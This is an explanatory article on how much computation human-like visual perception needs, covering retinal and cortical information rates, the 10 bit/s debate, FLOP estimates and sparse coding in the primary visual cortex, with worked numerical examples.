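# How Much Computation Human-Like Visual Perception Requires

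## What does it mean to ask how much computation seeing requires?

To ask how much computation seeing requires is to ask how much arithmetic a computer would have to do every second to see as well as a person does. Visual perception is the process by which an animal uses light to work out what is around it. In people, it begins in the eyes and continues across a large part of the brain. Researchers study the monkey visual system as a stand-in for the human one, and about half of the monkey neocortex (the brain's outer sheet) serves vision, according to *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012).

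Several researchers have estimated how much computation vision requires as a step towards an estimate for the whole brain, and their results differ by many factors of ten. For the whole brain, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) attributes the uncertainty mainly to not knowing how much biological detail matters. For vision, we also don't know how much of the image matters. People act on a tiny part of the light pattern that reaches them. If the visual system discards most of it, perhaps a machine can too, and would need far less computing power.

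### From the eye to the cortex

Light falls on the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, where photoreceptors turn it into a continuously varying voltage. Each eye has about 6 million cones, the photoreceptors used for daylight and colour vision. They are packed most densely in the fovea, the small central part of the retina used for seeing fine detail. Their signals pass through intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Ganglion cells signal in spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses.

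The optic nerve carries features, which are properties the retina has already computed from the image, such as a spot being brighter than its surroundings. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the retina's circuits compress the visual signal at least tenfold.

Most of the fibres that serve conscious sight end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain. Others go to the superior colliculus, which helps to direct the eyes. *Object recognition in primates* (Quaia and Krauzlis, 2024) describes how cells in the relay station respond best to a bright centre with a dark surround, or the reverse. These cells pass their signals to V1, the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to edges at a particular angle in a particular place. Zheng and Meister picture V1 as some 10,000 modules working in parallel. Each has about 100,000 neurons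 and computes a full set of features for one small patch of the visual field.

From V1, signals pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. Neurons further along this route respond to more complex features. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes V4 neurons that respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and inferior temporal neurons that respond to more complex shapes. A parallel route, the dorsal stream, processes motion and helps guide the eyes and hands. Each cortical area starts to respond only about 10 milliseconds after the one before, and activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of the inferior temporal cortex about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye.

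V1 has roughly thirty times as many output neurons as there are neurons in its input, so the visual pathway does not narrow at every stage. DiCarlo and colleagues explain this expansion by the cortex's need to recognize an object even when its image changes. A car produces a very different pattern on the retina when it moves a little, turns or drives into shade. Later stages cannot add information about the car that the eye did not supply, but the cortex can rearrange the information until a simple weighted sum of neural responses separates cars from everything else. This rearranging takes computation even when it discards nothing, so a large part of the computation in seeing may have little to do with how much of the image is discarded.

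### Bits, operations and the difference between running and training

Two units recur in this subject, and they measure different things. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can single out one item from about a million, so a person who thinks of an item in a few seconds, in the game of Twenty Questions, is choosing at a rate of 10 bits per second (bit/s) or less. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average uncertainty is the entropy

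H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of possibility i. A traffic light that is as often red as green carries 1 bit per glance. One that is green 99% of the time carries about 0.08.

A rate in bit/s also depends on which differences are counted. Zheng and Meister count the difference between a typist holding a key for 91 milliseconds and for 92 as noise, because it doesn't change the text. For this reason, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses the term "task-relevant information flow". The same person can have different rates for different tasks, even at the same moment.

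A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. The number of bits a computation takes in or produces doesn't determine how many FLOP it uses, and one with a small output can still use many. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, takes in a photograph of about 1.2 million bits and assigns it to one of 1,000 categories, which is an answer of 10 bits. ResNet-152, a later network for the same task, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. That is a billion FLOP for each bit of the answer.

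Those 10¹⁰ FLOP are for running the network once. Training it, by adjusting its internal numbers over many example images until it classified well, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. Training is done once and its computation is counted as a total, while running continues as long as the system is looking at something, so it is measured as a rate. Brain-based estimates such as Carlsmith's are estimates of the computation needed for running.

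A computer needs memory and communication as well as arithmetic. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons) on 27 processors. He could not store that many connections, so his program regenerated them each time it needed them, and one second of simulated activity took 50 days. Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming adequate memory and communication, so a figure in FLOP/s is not enough to identify which actual machine would be sufficient.

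### Four meanings of "sparse"

People who call vision sparse can mean compression, sparse activity, selective sampling or skipped computation. The four often occur together, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A single street scene can illustrate the differences. A woman is waiting at the kerb to cross. A bus is coming, a cyclist is overtaking it, and around them are parked cars, shop signs and a blank sky.

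Compression means describing the input in fewer bits than it arrived in. A camera on a lamp post compresses the scene when it saves it as a video file, but it first reads every pixel at full resolution, and compressing them takes extra arithmetic. The file isn't sparse in any other way either, since about half the bits in a well-compressed file are ones.

Sparse activity means that only a small share of the units is active at any moment. Suppose a program places a hundred edge detectors, each tuned to a different angle, at every point of the picture. Few respond along the side of the bus, and none in the sky. But there are far more detectors than pixels, so the description may be no shorter. An ordinary program also calculates every detector's response in full, even though most turn out to be zero.

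A system that samples selectively takes in some parts of the scene finely and the rest coarsely or not at all, as the woman does when she looks at the bus. Quaia and Krauzlis put the human visual field at about 180 by 120 degrees and the fovea at about 2 degrees across, so covering the whole field with the fovea would take 5,400 fixations, or 18 minutes at five eye movements a second. That is too slow for crossing a road, so coarser vision away from the fovea has to find the bus before the eyes can move to it. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* reports that inferior temporal neurons, which are further up the visual system, respond across 70 degrees when one object stands on a blank screen, but only within about 8 degrees of the point of gaze in a complex natural scene. A camera with a long lens trained on the bus also samples selectively, but it can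 still store every pixel it gets and run every operation of a large network on them.

Skipped computation is arithmetic left out because its input is zero, unchanged or judged unimportant. The lamp-post camera does not move, so a program can compare each frame with the last and recompute only the patches where the bus and the cyclist are. If the comparison is exact, the program gets the same result as it would by recomputing everything, but with less work. It loses no detail and does not need fewer active units. Skipped computation lowers the number of operations by definition, while the other three lower it only if somebody builds a system that takes advantage of them.

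### The formula behind the estimates

Most estimates come down to one multiplication:

C = N × a × r × c

C is the computing power in FLOP/s. N is the number of elements, which may be pixels, nerve fibres, synapses or image tokens (the lists of numbers by which some neural networks represent patches of an image). The system processes a fraction a of these elements and updates them r times per second, using c operations per update. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, from the Future of Humanity Institute, includes an estimate of this kind for a coarse model of the whole brain. It multiplies 10¹³ connections by 100 updates per second and 1 operation per update to get 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The estimate counts every connection at every update, so a is implicitly 1.

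A hypothetical machine with a million pixels, 10 updates a second and 10,000 operations per pixel illustrates the effect of a. Processing every pixel takes 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while processing one in a hundred takes 10⁹. But the machine has to examine every pixel to choose which ones to process. If this selection takes 100 operations per pixel, it adds 10⁹ FLOP/s whatever the value of a.

| Fraction processed (a) | Cost if choosing is free | Cost with choosing included | Saving, with choosing included |
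|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹¹ FLOP/s | no choice to make | none |
| 0.1 | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 9-fold |
| 0.01 | 10⁹ FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s | 50-fold |
| 0.0001 | 10⁷ FLOP/s | 1.01 × 10⁹ FLOP/s | 99-fold |

Once the machine processes fewer than one pixel in a hundred, skipping more of the image saves little computation, because most of the computation goes to selecting which pixels to skip. A selection method that needed less computation would lower that threshold.

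It is just as easy to confuse a, the share of elements that need processing, with the share of information that remains at the end. AlexNet processes the whole photograph, so its a is 1, even though its answer holds only about a hundred-thousandth of the photograph's bits.

Low activity in neurons may not reduce computation either. Suppose each neuron in a simulation fires once a second and has 10,000 synapses. A program that updates the whole network every 0.1 milliseconds updates each neuron 10,000 times a second, whether or not it is active. A program that updates a neuron only when a spike arrives skips the idle steps, but each neuron receives 10,000 spikes a second, so the program makes about as many updates. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap concludes that the two methods run about equally fast under these conditions. If the neurons fired once every ten seconds instead, the spike-driven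 program would need only 1,000 updates per neuron each second, while the other would still make 10,000. If an estimate already counts spikes, r includes the low activity, and multiplying by a small a as well would count it twice.

### Three things that could count as seeing

How small a can be depends on what the machine has to reproduce. One demanding standard is that it must reproduce the firing of neurons. A model of the woman's optic nerves would then have to produce the right spikes on some two million fibres, including those that carry the edge of an awning she will never think about. The model couldn't leave out anything that changes the spikes, even if it is useless to her.

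Another answer is that a machine must match people on visual tasks, such as telling when it is safe to cross a road, by any method. DiCarlo and colleagues note that engineers might be content with a system that performs as well as people do even if it looks nothing like a brain, provided that everyone agrees on the images, tasks and measures. The computation required then depends on the task. Much of the research concerns "core object recognition", the ability to name or sort an object in the central part of the visual field within 200 milliseconds despite changes in its position, size, angle and background. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* calls this an important subproblem but states that it does not cover all of primate vision. Tracking a cyclist, judging a gap in traffic and stepping round a puddle are also visual tasks, and they may need more computation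 than naming a bus.

The remaining possibility is to match a person's visual experience, meaning how the street looks to her. If she experiences the shop signs in the corner of her eye in detail, the machine needs that detail even though she doesn't use it. If she only has the impression of detail, the machine may need much less. Carlsmith leaves out conscious experience and defines a task purely as a relation between inputs and outputs. This makes the question easier to handle, but an estimate based on that definition cannot settle how much computation visual experience requires.

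### Why "enough" is easier to show than "necessary"

Carlsmith compares the exercise to planning a bridge. Someone who wants to know whether they have enough bricks can count those in the old bridge nearby. If it contains 100,000, then that many are enough for such a bridge, but the count does not show whether a better design would need only half as many.

Nearly all estimates of the computation in vision start from a working example, which shows at most that a given amount of computation is enough with the right software. Mechanistic estimates count brain parts and the operations needed to model each one. Functional estimates take an artificial system that does part of the brain's job and scale up the computation it uses. AlexNet, for example, has 650,000 units, but Zheng and Meister point out that nobody designed it to have as few as possible. Models of single neurons show the problem more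 clearly. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model that Izhikevich published in 2003 reproduces a similar range of firing patterns with 13. Treating the first figure as a requirement for producing those patterns would overstate the computation needed by a factor of about ninety.

To show that a given amount of computation is necessary, one would have to show that no program could do the job with less. A system's poor performance doesn't show this, because the system may simply have the wrong program. Carlsmith says that none of the methods he discusses is a direct guide to the minimum. But Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. For such a task, the computation the brain's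 method uses would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith reports this view but doesn't investigate it.

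## How much of what reaches the eye does a person use?

The estimates so far count what a working brain or machine contains. Researchers can also measure how much of the incoming information a person's behaviour depends on. If behaviour depends on very little of it, one might expect seeing to need little computation. Zheng and Meister collected such measurements and estimate that the senses can take in about 10⁹ bit/s and that people act on about 10 bit/s. They call the ratio, 10⁸, the "sifting number".

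### From the cones to the optic nerve

The larger figure comes from the cones. A cone's voltage can range over about 100 millivolts. In good light it fluctuates by about 1 millivolt even when the light stays the same, so the cone can signal about 100 distinguishable levels. Its voltage can change about 20 times a second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel of this kind can carry information:

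capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the power ratio is 100², or 10,000, and its base-2 logarithm is about 13.3. Multiplying by 20 gives roughly 270 bit/s per cone, or 1.6 gigabits per second for the 6 million cones in one eye.

The cones would reach this capacity of 1.6 gigabits per second only if the light on each one varied over its full range and independently of the light on its neighbours. In ordinary scenes, the light on one cone is a good guide to the light on the next, so the cones of someone looking at a wall carry far less information about it.

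Zheng and Meister estimate the optic nerve's information rate at 100 megabits per second, based on a million fibres each firing 50 spikes per second, with 2 bits per spike. This is an upper limit, since only strong stimuli make the fibres fire that fast on average.

Koch, McLean and colleagues got a lower figure in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) by recording from guinea pig retinas. They showed the retinas films that imitated eye movements, moving objects and the animal's own motion through natural scenes, and repeated each film many times. Any variation in the spikes between repeats was noise. Subtracting the entropy of this noise from the spikes' total entropy left the information about the film, which averaged 6 to 13 bit/s per cell, depending on cell type. The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres and so carries about 875,000 bit/s. The human optic nerve has about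 ten times as many fibres, and Live Science reported the corresponding human rate as roughly 10 million bit/s.

Most of the tenfold gap between the two estimates comes from the firing rate. Zheng and Meister assume 50 spikes per second, but the guinea pig cells averaged 3 to 10. Each spike carried about 2 bits, as Zheng and Meister assume. Koch and colleagues also found that the information per spike falls from about 3.5 bits in the cells that fire least to about 1 in those that fire most, because rare events are more informative than common ones. Multiplying a high firing rate by an average number of bits per spike therefore overstates the total. In an extreme case, the ganglion cells of awake mice fire about 34 times a second but carry only 7.5 bit/s each, according to *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*.

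The guinea pig figure has weaknesses too. It treats every cell as an independent channel, though neighbouring cells partly repeat one another, and it assumes that human cells carry as much information as a guinea pig's. The rate also depends on what the eye is looking at. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports only 2 to 3 bit/s for rabbit cells responding to a flashing spot, and *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* (Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that ganglion cells fire faster and convey more information in brighter light. Still, for ordinary viewing, 10 million bit/s has better support than 100 million.

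### How the retina removes redundancy

Part of the drop between the cones and the optic nerve happens because the retina leaves out what is predictable. In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that people can guess most parts of a picture from the neighboring parts, and that their mistakes cluster at the outlines of objects. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of the senses recode their input to remove this redundancy while keeping most of the information. Neuroscientists call his proposal the efficient coding hypothesis.

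A small example illustrates the saving. Take a row of 16 pixels that crosses the edge of an awning, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

100, 100, 101, 101, 100, 100, 101, 101, 180, 180, 181, 181, 180, 180, 181, 181

At 8 bits per pixel, the row takes 128 bits. A program could instead store the first pixel in full and, for each pixel after that, only its difference from the one before. Most differences are tiny, so the program would give those the shortest codes.

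| Difference | Code | Bits each | Occurrences | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| +1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| −1 | 110 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Any other | 111, then the difference in 9 bits | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The differences take 34 bits and the first pixel takes 8, so the whole row takes 42 bits, a third of the original. Adding the differences back up restores every pixel exactly. The method saves bits only because neighbouring pixels are alike. In a row of random values, nearly every difference would need 12 bits, and the row would grow to about 188 bits. The method also requires 15 subtractions to encode the row and 15 additions to decode it.

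A ganglion cell that compares a centre with its surround does something similar. A simplified version would subtract the average brightness of the eight pixels around a central pixel from that pixel's own brightness. On an even patch of awning at brightness 180, the result is zero. If three of the eight neighbours lie across the edge at brightness 100, the average falls to 150 and the result is 30. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* describes how horizontal and amacrine cells in the retina adjust signals on their way from the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells.

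Some ganglion cells also respond mainly to change over time. When Koch and colleagues imitated a sudden eye movement, brisk-transient cells fired short bursts that peaked above 300 spikes per second, while brisk-sustained cells peaked at about 150 and kept firing for longer. Other types respond to motion in a particular direction or to local edges. In the primate retina, each type covers the whole visual field with little overlap between its cells, so the brain receives several differently filtered versions of the same image.

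This division of labour may save energy as well as bits. Koch and colleagues calculate that sending 300 bit/s would take about 140 spikes per second in total through cells that average 4 spikes per second, and about 270 through cells that average 40. Because spikes use a lot of energy, this favours many slow fibres over a few fast ones.

Efficient coding does not explain everything the retina does. The guinea pig cells used only about 30% of the capacity that their firing rates allowed. In awake mice, each spike carried about 0.3 bits, compared with 2.3 in retinas kept in a dish. However, the image was easier to recover from the awake responses with a simple weighted sum, so some redundancy may be useful to later stages of visual processing. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) reports that redundancy in the cortex grew as monkeys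 learned to judge the orientation of patterns.

The retina accounts for only a small part of the sifting number. It reduces 1.6 billion bit/s to 10 million, a factor of 160, and much of that reduction removes redundancy in the cones' signals without losing information. A factor of about a million remains between the optic nerve and behaviour.

Researchers disagree about where in the brain most visual information is lost. *The restless brain* gives a figure of only 10⁴ bit/s for the layer of the primary visual cortex (V1) that receives signals from the eyes, which would put much of the loss before the cortex. Zheng and Meister write that the signals reach V1 with little loss. Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, also places the main loss later, at the output of V1. On that account, V1 receives most of the image, and a machine that imitated V1 would have to process most of it too.

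### How researchers arrive at 10 bits per second

Typing is the simplest case. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. If every key were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 or 6 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1. The typist therefore works at about 10 bit/s. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

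Blindfolded cube solving separates perception from movement. The competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bit/s.

To check whether having to remember the cube slows its inspection, Zheng and Meister look at a contest in which people memorize the order of a shuffled pack of cards and must wait until five minutes after first seeing the pack before recalling it. A pack has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. The 2018 record holder inspected the pack for 12.74 seconds, which gives 18 bit/s, so the longer wait did not lower the rate. The rate is lower in a contest with strings of ones and zeros, where the record is 1,467 digits in five minutes, or 4.9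 bit/s.

Some tasks give higher rates. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bit/s for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The speech figure doesn't account for some of the redundancy in language, so the true rate is lower. The object figure comes from an experiment published in 1956 by the engineer George Sziklai, who showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognized at least one object, most recognized two, and one person named three. If the viewer might have named any of a thousand objects, each one recognized conveys 10 bits, and two in half a second come to 40 bit/s. Assuming ten thousand possible objects would raise the figure only to 53. But this rate is for a single flash, and the viewers did not have to sustain it.

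| Stage | Calculation | Rate in bit/s | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 6 million × 270 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | Upper limit |
| Optic nerve, Zheng and Meister | 1 million × 50 × 2 | 10⁸ | Upper limit, strong stimuli |
| Optic nerve, scaled from Koch and colleagues | 1 million × about 9 | About 10⁷ | Natural scenes, cells treated as independent |
| Recognizing objects | 2 × 10 bits in 0.5 seconds | 40 | One brief flash |
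| Typing | 10 × 1 | 10 | Sustained work |

Zhaoping uses 40 bit/s, which is a more relevant figure for vision than 10. With that figure, the rate falls by a factor of about 250,000 between the optic nerve and recognition. This factor is 400 times smaller than the sifting number.

### What the count leaves out

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that perception on its own gives a rate similar to the typist's, in reply to the objection that her fingers are too slow to show how much she takes in. Blindfolded cube solvers also tend to spend about as much time inspecting the cube as turning it, which would be odd if movement were what limited their speed.

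The complaint that the task decides what counts as information is harder to answer. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that, without a task, the number of bits in a behaviour depends on how finely someone measures it. A person scratching a toe produces more bits if an observer records the movement in microns than in centimetres. Setting a task solves this by treating some differences as irrelevant, such as how long a typist holds down a key.

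But the typist also sits upright, moves her eyes along the line and corrects the path of each finger, none of which the text records. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in higher rates, estimates in the essay *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture alone takes 465 bit/s. These critics are right that 10 bit/s is not the output of the whole body, but the capacity of the cones is still more than 3 million times Angle's figure.

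Vision also guides behaviour in ways that people can't report. Zhaoping describes an experiment in which viewers searched for the one bar tilted differently from the rest. The researchers showed one of the other bars to the right eye and everything else to the left. People can't tell which eye a bar is shown to, and the search didn't require them to. Yet when this bar and the target were 12 degrees from the centre of the image, 75% of first eye movements went to the bar shown to the right eye. The signal probably came from V1, because it is the only visual area of the cortex with many neurons that respond to one eye alone. Counting correct answers would miss this use of visual information.

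Zheng and Meister's own reply about unconscious processing concerns learning. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which limited the edges they saw to a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganized itself. Even if it had adapted perfectly, it would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information on the range of angles. This is a good argument against the idea that every unnoticed image leaves a detailed record in the brain. It doesn't address Sauerbrei's point, because the signals that keep a person upright matter at the time even if the brain stores none of them.

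Two publications from 2026 accept the estimate and build on it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* uses it to question whether brain implants with more electrodes would let people act faster. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, takes it as evidence that the brain has a fast mode for handling sensory signals and a slow one for storing and using information. Neither changes the fact that the estimate depends on the task. Although 10 bit/s is a good estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices, it is a poor estimate of everything their visual system does for them.

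### Why few bits need not mean few operations

Zheng and Meister ask why a brain needs billions of neurons to process 10 bit/s. They can see why the sensory parts need so many, since those parts process the whole image in parallel, but the rest of the brain puzzles them. The prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and decisions, has about as many neurons as V1, while a model of a simple decision that reproduces many experimental results needs only 2,000. Their question may lead a reader to think that processing at a low rate should need little computation, but they do not conclude this about vision.

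Entropy measures how many possibilities remain open, not how much work it takes to find the right one. Factoring shows the difference clearly. In 2019 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues found the two prime factors of a 795-bit number, which took about 900 core-years, or one processor core running for 900 years. Their answer was only about 400 bits long, since either prime determines the other. In Shannon's terms the computation produced no new information, because the number already determines its factors. Multiplying the two primes back together involves the same bits but takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

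Recognizing an object is a milder example, because the object may be hard to identify even when the pixels determine what it is. AlexNet needs about a billion FLOP for each photograph. At one photograph a second, it would use 10⁹ FLOP/s to produce at most 10 bit/s, the same rate as the typist. ResNet-152 would use ten times as much computation for the same output rate. High bit rates can also require little computation. For example, a router can pass on streaming high-definition video, at about 5 million bit/s, with almost no arithmetic.

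Dividing an estimate of computation by the sifting number gives absurd results. The hypothetical million-pixel machine described earlier needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s to process every pixel. Dividing by 10⁸ would leave it 1,000 FLOP/s. At 10 updates a second, it receives 10 million pixel values per second. It could therefore perform one operation on one value in ten thousand and would have to ignore the rest.

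The calculation wrongly uses the share of bits that ends up in the answer as the value of a. The two would match only if the system knew in advance which elements the answer would depend on, and people's needs change too quickly for that. Meister told The Transmitter that a driver's eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer, and that each glance calls for a different 10 bits. Similarly, the woman at the kerb may act only on the bus, but she would have had to act on the cyclist if he had swerved towards her. Her visual system therefore had to process him to some extent to determine that he didn't matter.

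The number of inputs gives a firmer lower limit on computation than the number of bits in the answer. If an answer depends on n numbers, and the program doesn't use some of them to decide which others to skip, it needs at least n − 1 operations, because each operation combines at most two numbers into one. For 6 million cones read 20 times a second, that is about 1.2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, whether the answer is 1 bit long or 1,000. A program that samples selectively can go below this limit, but choosing what to sample also takes computation.

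The low bit rate does limit how much information has to pass from seeing to whatever uses the result. At 40 bit/s, an hour of recognized objects fits in 18 kilobytes. A machine that needs to pass on only as much as a person acts on therefore needs very little bandwidth between its vision and planning systems, and little storage for the results. But a machine can pass on more than that. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and a traffic camera can report on every vehicle in view at once.

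Engineers have tried to restore sight to blind people by placing electrodes in the eye and stimulating the ganglion cells directly, which requires sending image data at roughly the rate of the optic nerve. After decades of work, all the patients with these implants remain legally blind, according to Zheng and Meister, who prefer a device, already practical in 2018, that speaks the names and locations of nearby objects and people. Speech is fast enough to carry what the user needs, but the computer still has to find and recognize the objects before it can name them.

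## Does the visual cortex describe a scene with few active neurons?

Most neurons in V1 fire rarely, even when a person is looking at a busy street. If a few active neurons are enough to describe the scene, a machine might save computation by calculating the activity of only those neurons. Neuroscientists had a theory of why the cortex would work this way well before they could count the active neurons directly.

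### Building an image from a few features

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of features:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y). Each φᵢ is a feature, in this case a small picture such as a bright bar on a dark background, and its weight aᵢ is the amount of that feature in the patch. Every patch uses the same features with different weights. Each weight corresponds to the activity of one neuron.

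Often several sets of weights describe a patch about equally well. The program chooses the set that minimizes

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each real pixel and the pixel that the weighted features produce. The part after the plus sign penalizes active weights. The function S is smallest at zero and rises on either side, so every active weight adds to E. σ sets the scale on which S measures the weights, and the constant λ determines how much accuracy the program gives up to keep weights near zero. Olshausen and Field got similar results with all three versions of S they tried, the simplest of which is the absolute value.

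In a simple example, the image has two pixels, with brightness 3 on the left and 4 on the right, and there are three features. Feature L, (1, 0), lights only the left pixel, R, (0, 1), lights only the right one, and B, (0.6, 0.8), lights both. Both λ and σ are 1, and S is the absolute value.

| Weights of L, R and B | Image they produce | Error | Penalty | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
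| 3, 4, 0 | 3, 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6, 8 | 25 | 12 | 37 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 3, 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | 2.7, 3.6 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Using B alone with a weight of 4.5 gives the lowest E. This makes the image slightly too dark, but it lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error.

The weights 3, 4 and 5 are the outputs of three fixed filters. Each filter multiplies every pixel by the matching value in its feature and adds the results, so the filter for B gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. All three filters respond because B overlaps with L and R, and adding the three features together with these weights produces an image twice as bright as the original. To get a sparse code, the program has to account for the overlaps, so that the weight on B reduces the other two to zero.

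Olshausen and Field started with random features and used a program to improve them, training it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. For each patch the program found the best weights, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the features slightly to lower E. After about 400,000 patches it had settled on 192 features. Nearly all were small, edge-like patterns with a particular angle and scale, much like the patterns that make simple cells in V1 respond. Olshausen and Field also tried principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated features without requiring sparse activity. Its patterns covered the whole patch, and most did not resemble those of any known cortical cell.

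The match with V1 was good but incomplete. The learned features were about 1.3 times as long as wide, while those of simple cells are about twice as long as wide. The model also left out cells that respond to a direction of motion and the more complicated cells further along the visual pathway. A 2019 review, *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, describes a complaint that early models of this kind produced only stereotyped edge detectors, while real V1 cells are more varied. Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer reproduced this variety by limiting the number of active neurons instead of their average activity.

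These results are good evidence that V1's features suit a sparse code. Researchers had to record V1 activity to find out whether it is sparse.

### How many V1 neurons respond to one image

In 2000 Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, reported recordings from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys films that imitated what a neuron receives as the eyes move across a photograph. In some films the picture covered only the neuron's receptive field, the region where light can make it fire. In others the picture was up to four times as wide. They measured how selective each neuron was across the n frames of a film:

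S = [1 − (mean response)² / (mean of the squared responses)] / (1 − 1/n)

This S is a percentage, unrelated to the penalty function above. It is 0% for a neuron that responds equally to every frame and 100% for one that responds to a single frame. Average S rose from 41% with the smallest pictures to 62% with the largest. Where the surroundings changed a neuron's response, they reduced it about 4.5 times as often as they increased it. This is roughly what we would expect if V1 neurons suppress one another when their features overlap.

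A neuron with a sparseness of 62% can still be active often. If a neuron is either fully on or fully off, S in a long film is the share of frames in which it is off, so an average of 62% corresponds to a neuron that is on in 38% of the frames. Vinje and Gallant also got similar values from sequences of striped patterns, so the effect may not be specific to natural scenes.

Their measure describes how often a single neuron responds, so it doesn't show how many respond together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, counted the active neurons directly. They gave neurons in two awake macaques a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and filmed 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other through a microscope. All were in layer 2, near the surface of V1. Each monkey kept its eyes on a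 dot while it was shown 2,250 patches of natural scenes. Each patch appeared three times, for one second each time.

On average, 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second responded strongly to a given image, or 0.49% and 0.42% of those recorded. Most of the neurons responded strongly to at least one image, so the low percentages don't come from a large group of unresponsive neurons.

"Strongly" here means that a neuron's response was more than half of its own highest response to any of the 2,250 images. A neuron at 40% of its peak did not count, though it might be firing rapidly. The figure may also depend on the number of images, because a larger set is more likely to include one that drives a neuron unusually hard, which raises the threshold for its responses to all the other images.

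Tang and colleagues tested whether the weaker responses matter by having a program guess, from the activity in a single trial, which of the 2,250 images the monkey was seeing. With all the neurons' responses, the program was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% for random guessing. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 28% and 21%. To get 99% of the full accuracy, they had to keep the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other. The strongest 0.5% of responses therefore carry a large share of the information, but a machine that computed only those would identify the image about half as often as one that computed them all.

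The share of active neurons depends on the animal, the stimulus and the threshold for counting a response. In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, Yoshida and Ohki (2020) recorded several hundred V1 neurons at a time in anaesthetized mice. They counted a neuron as responding if its response was statistically reliable and passed a low threshold. Each natural image activated 2.5% of the neurons, and 85% responded to at least one of 200 images. When the mice were shown moving stripes, 12.5% of the same neurons responded to each direction of motion.

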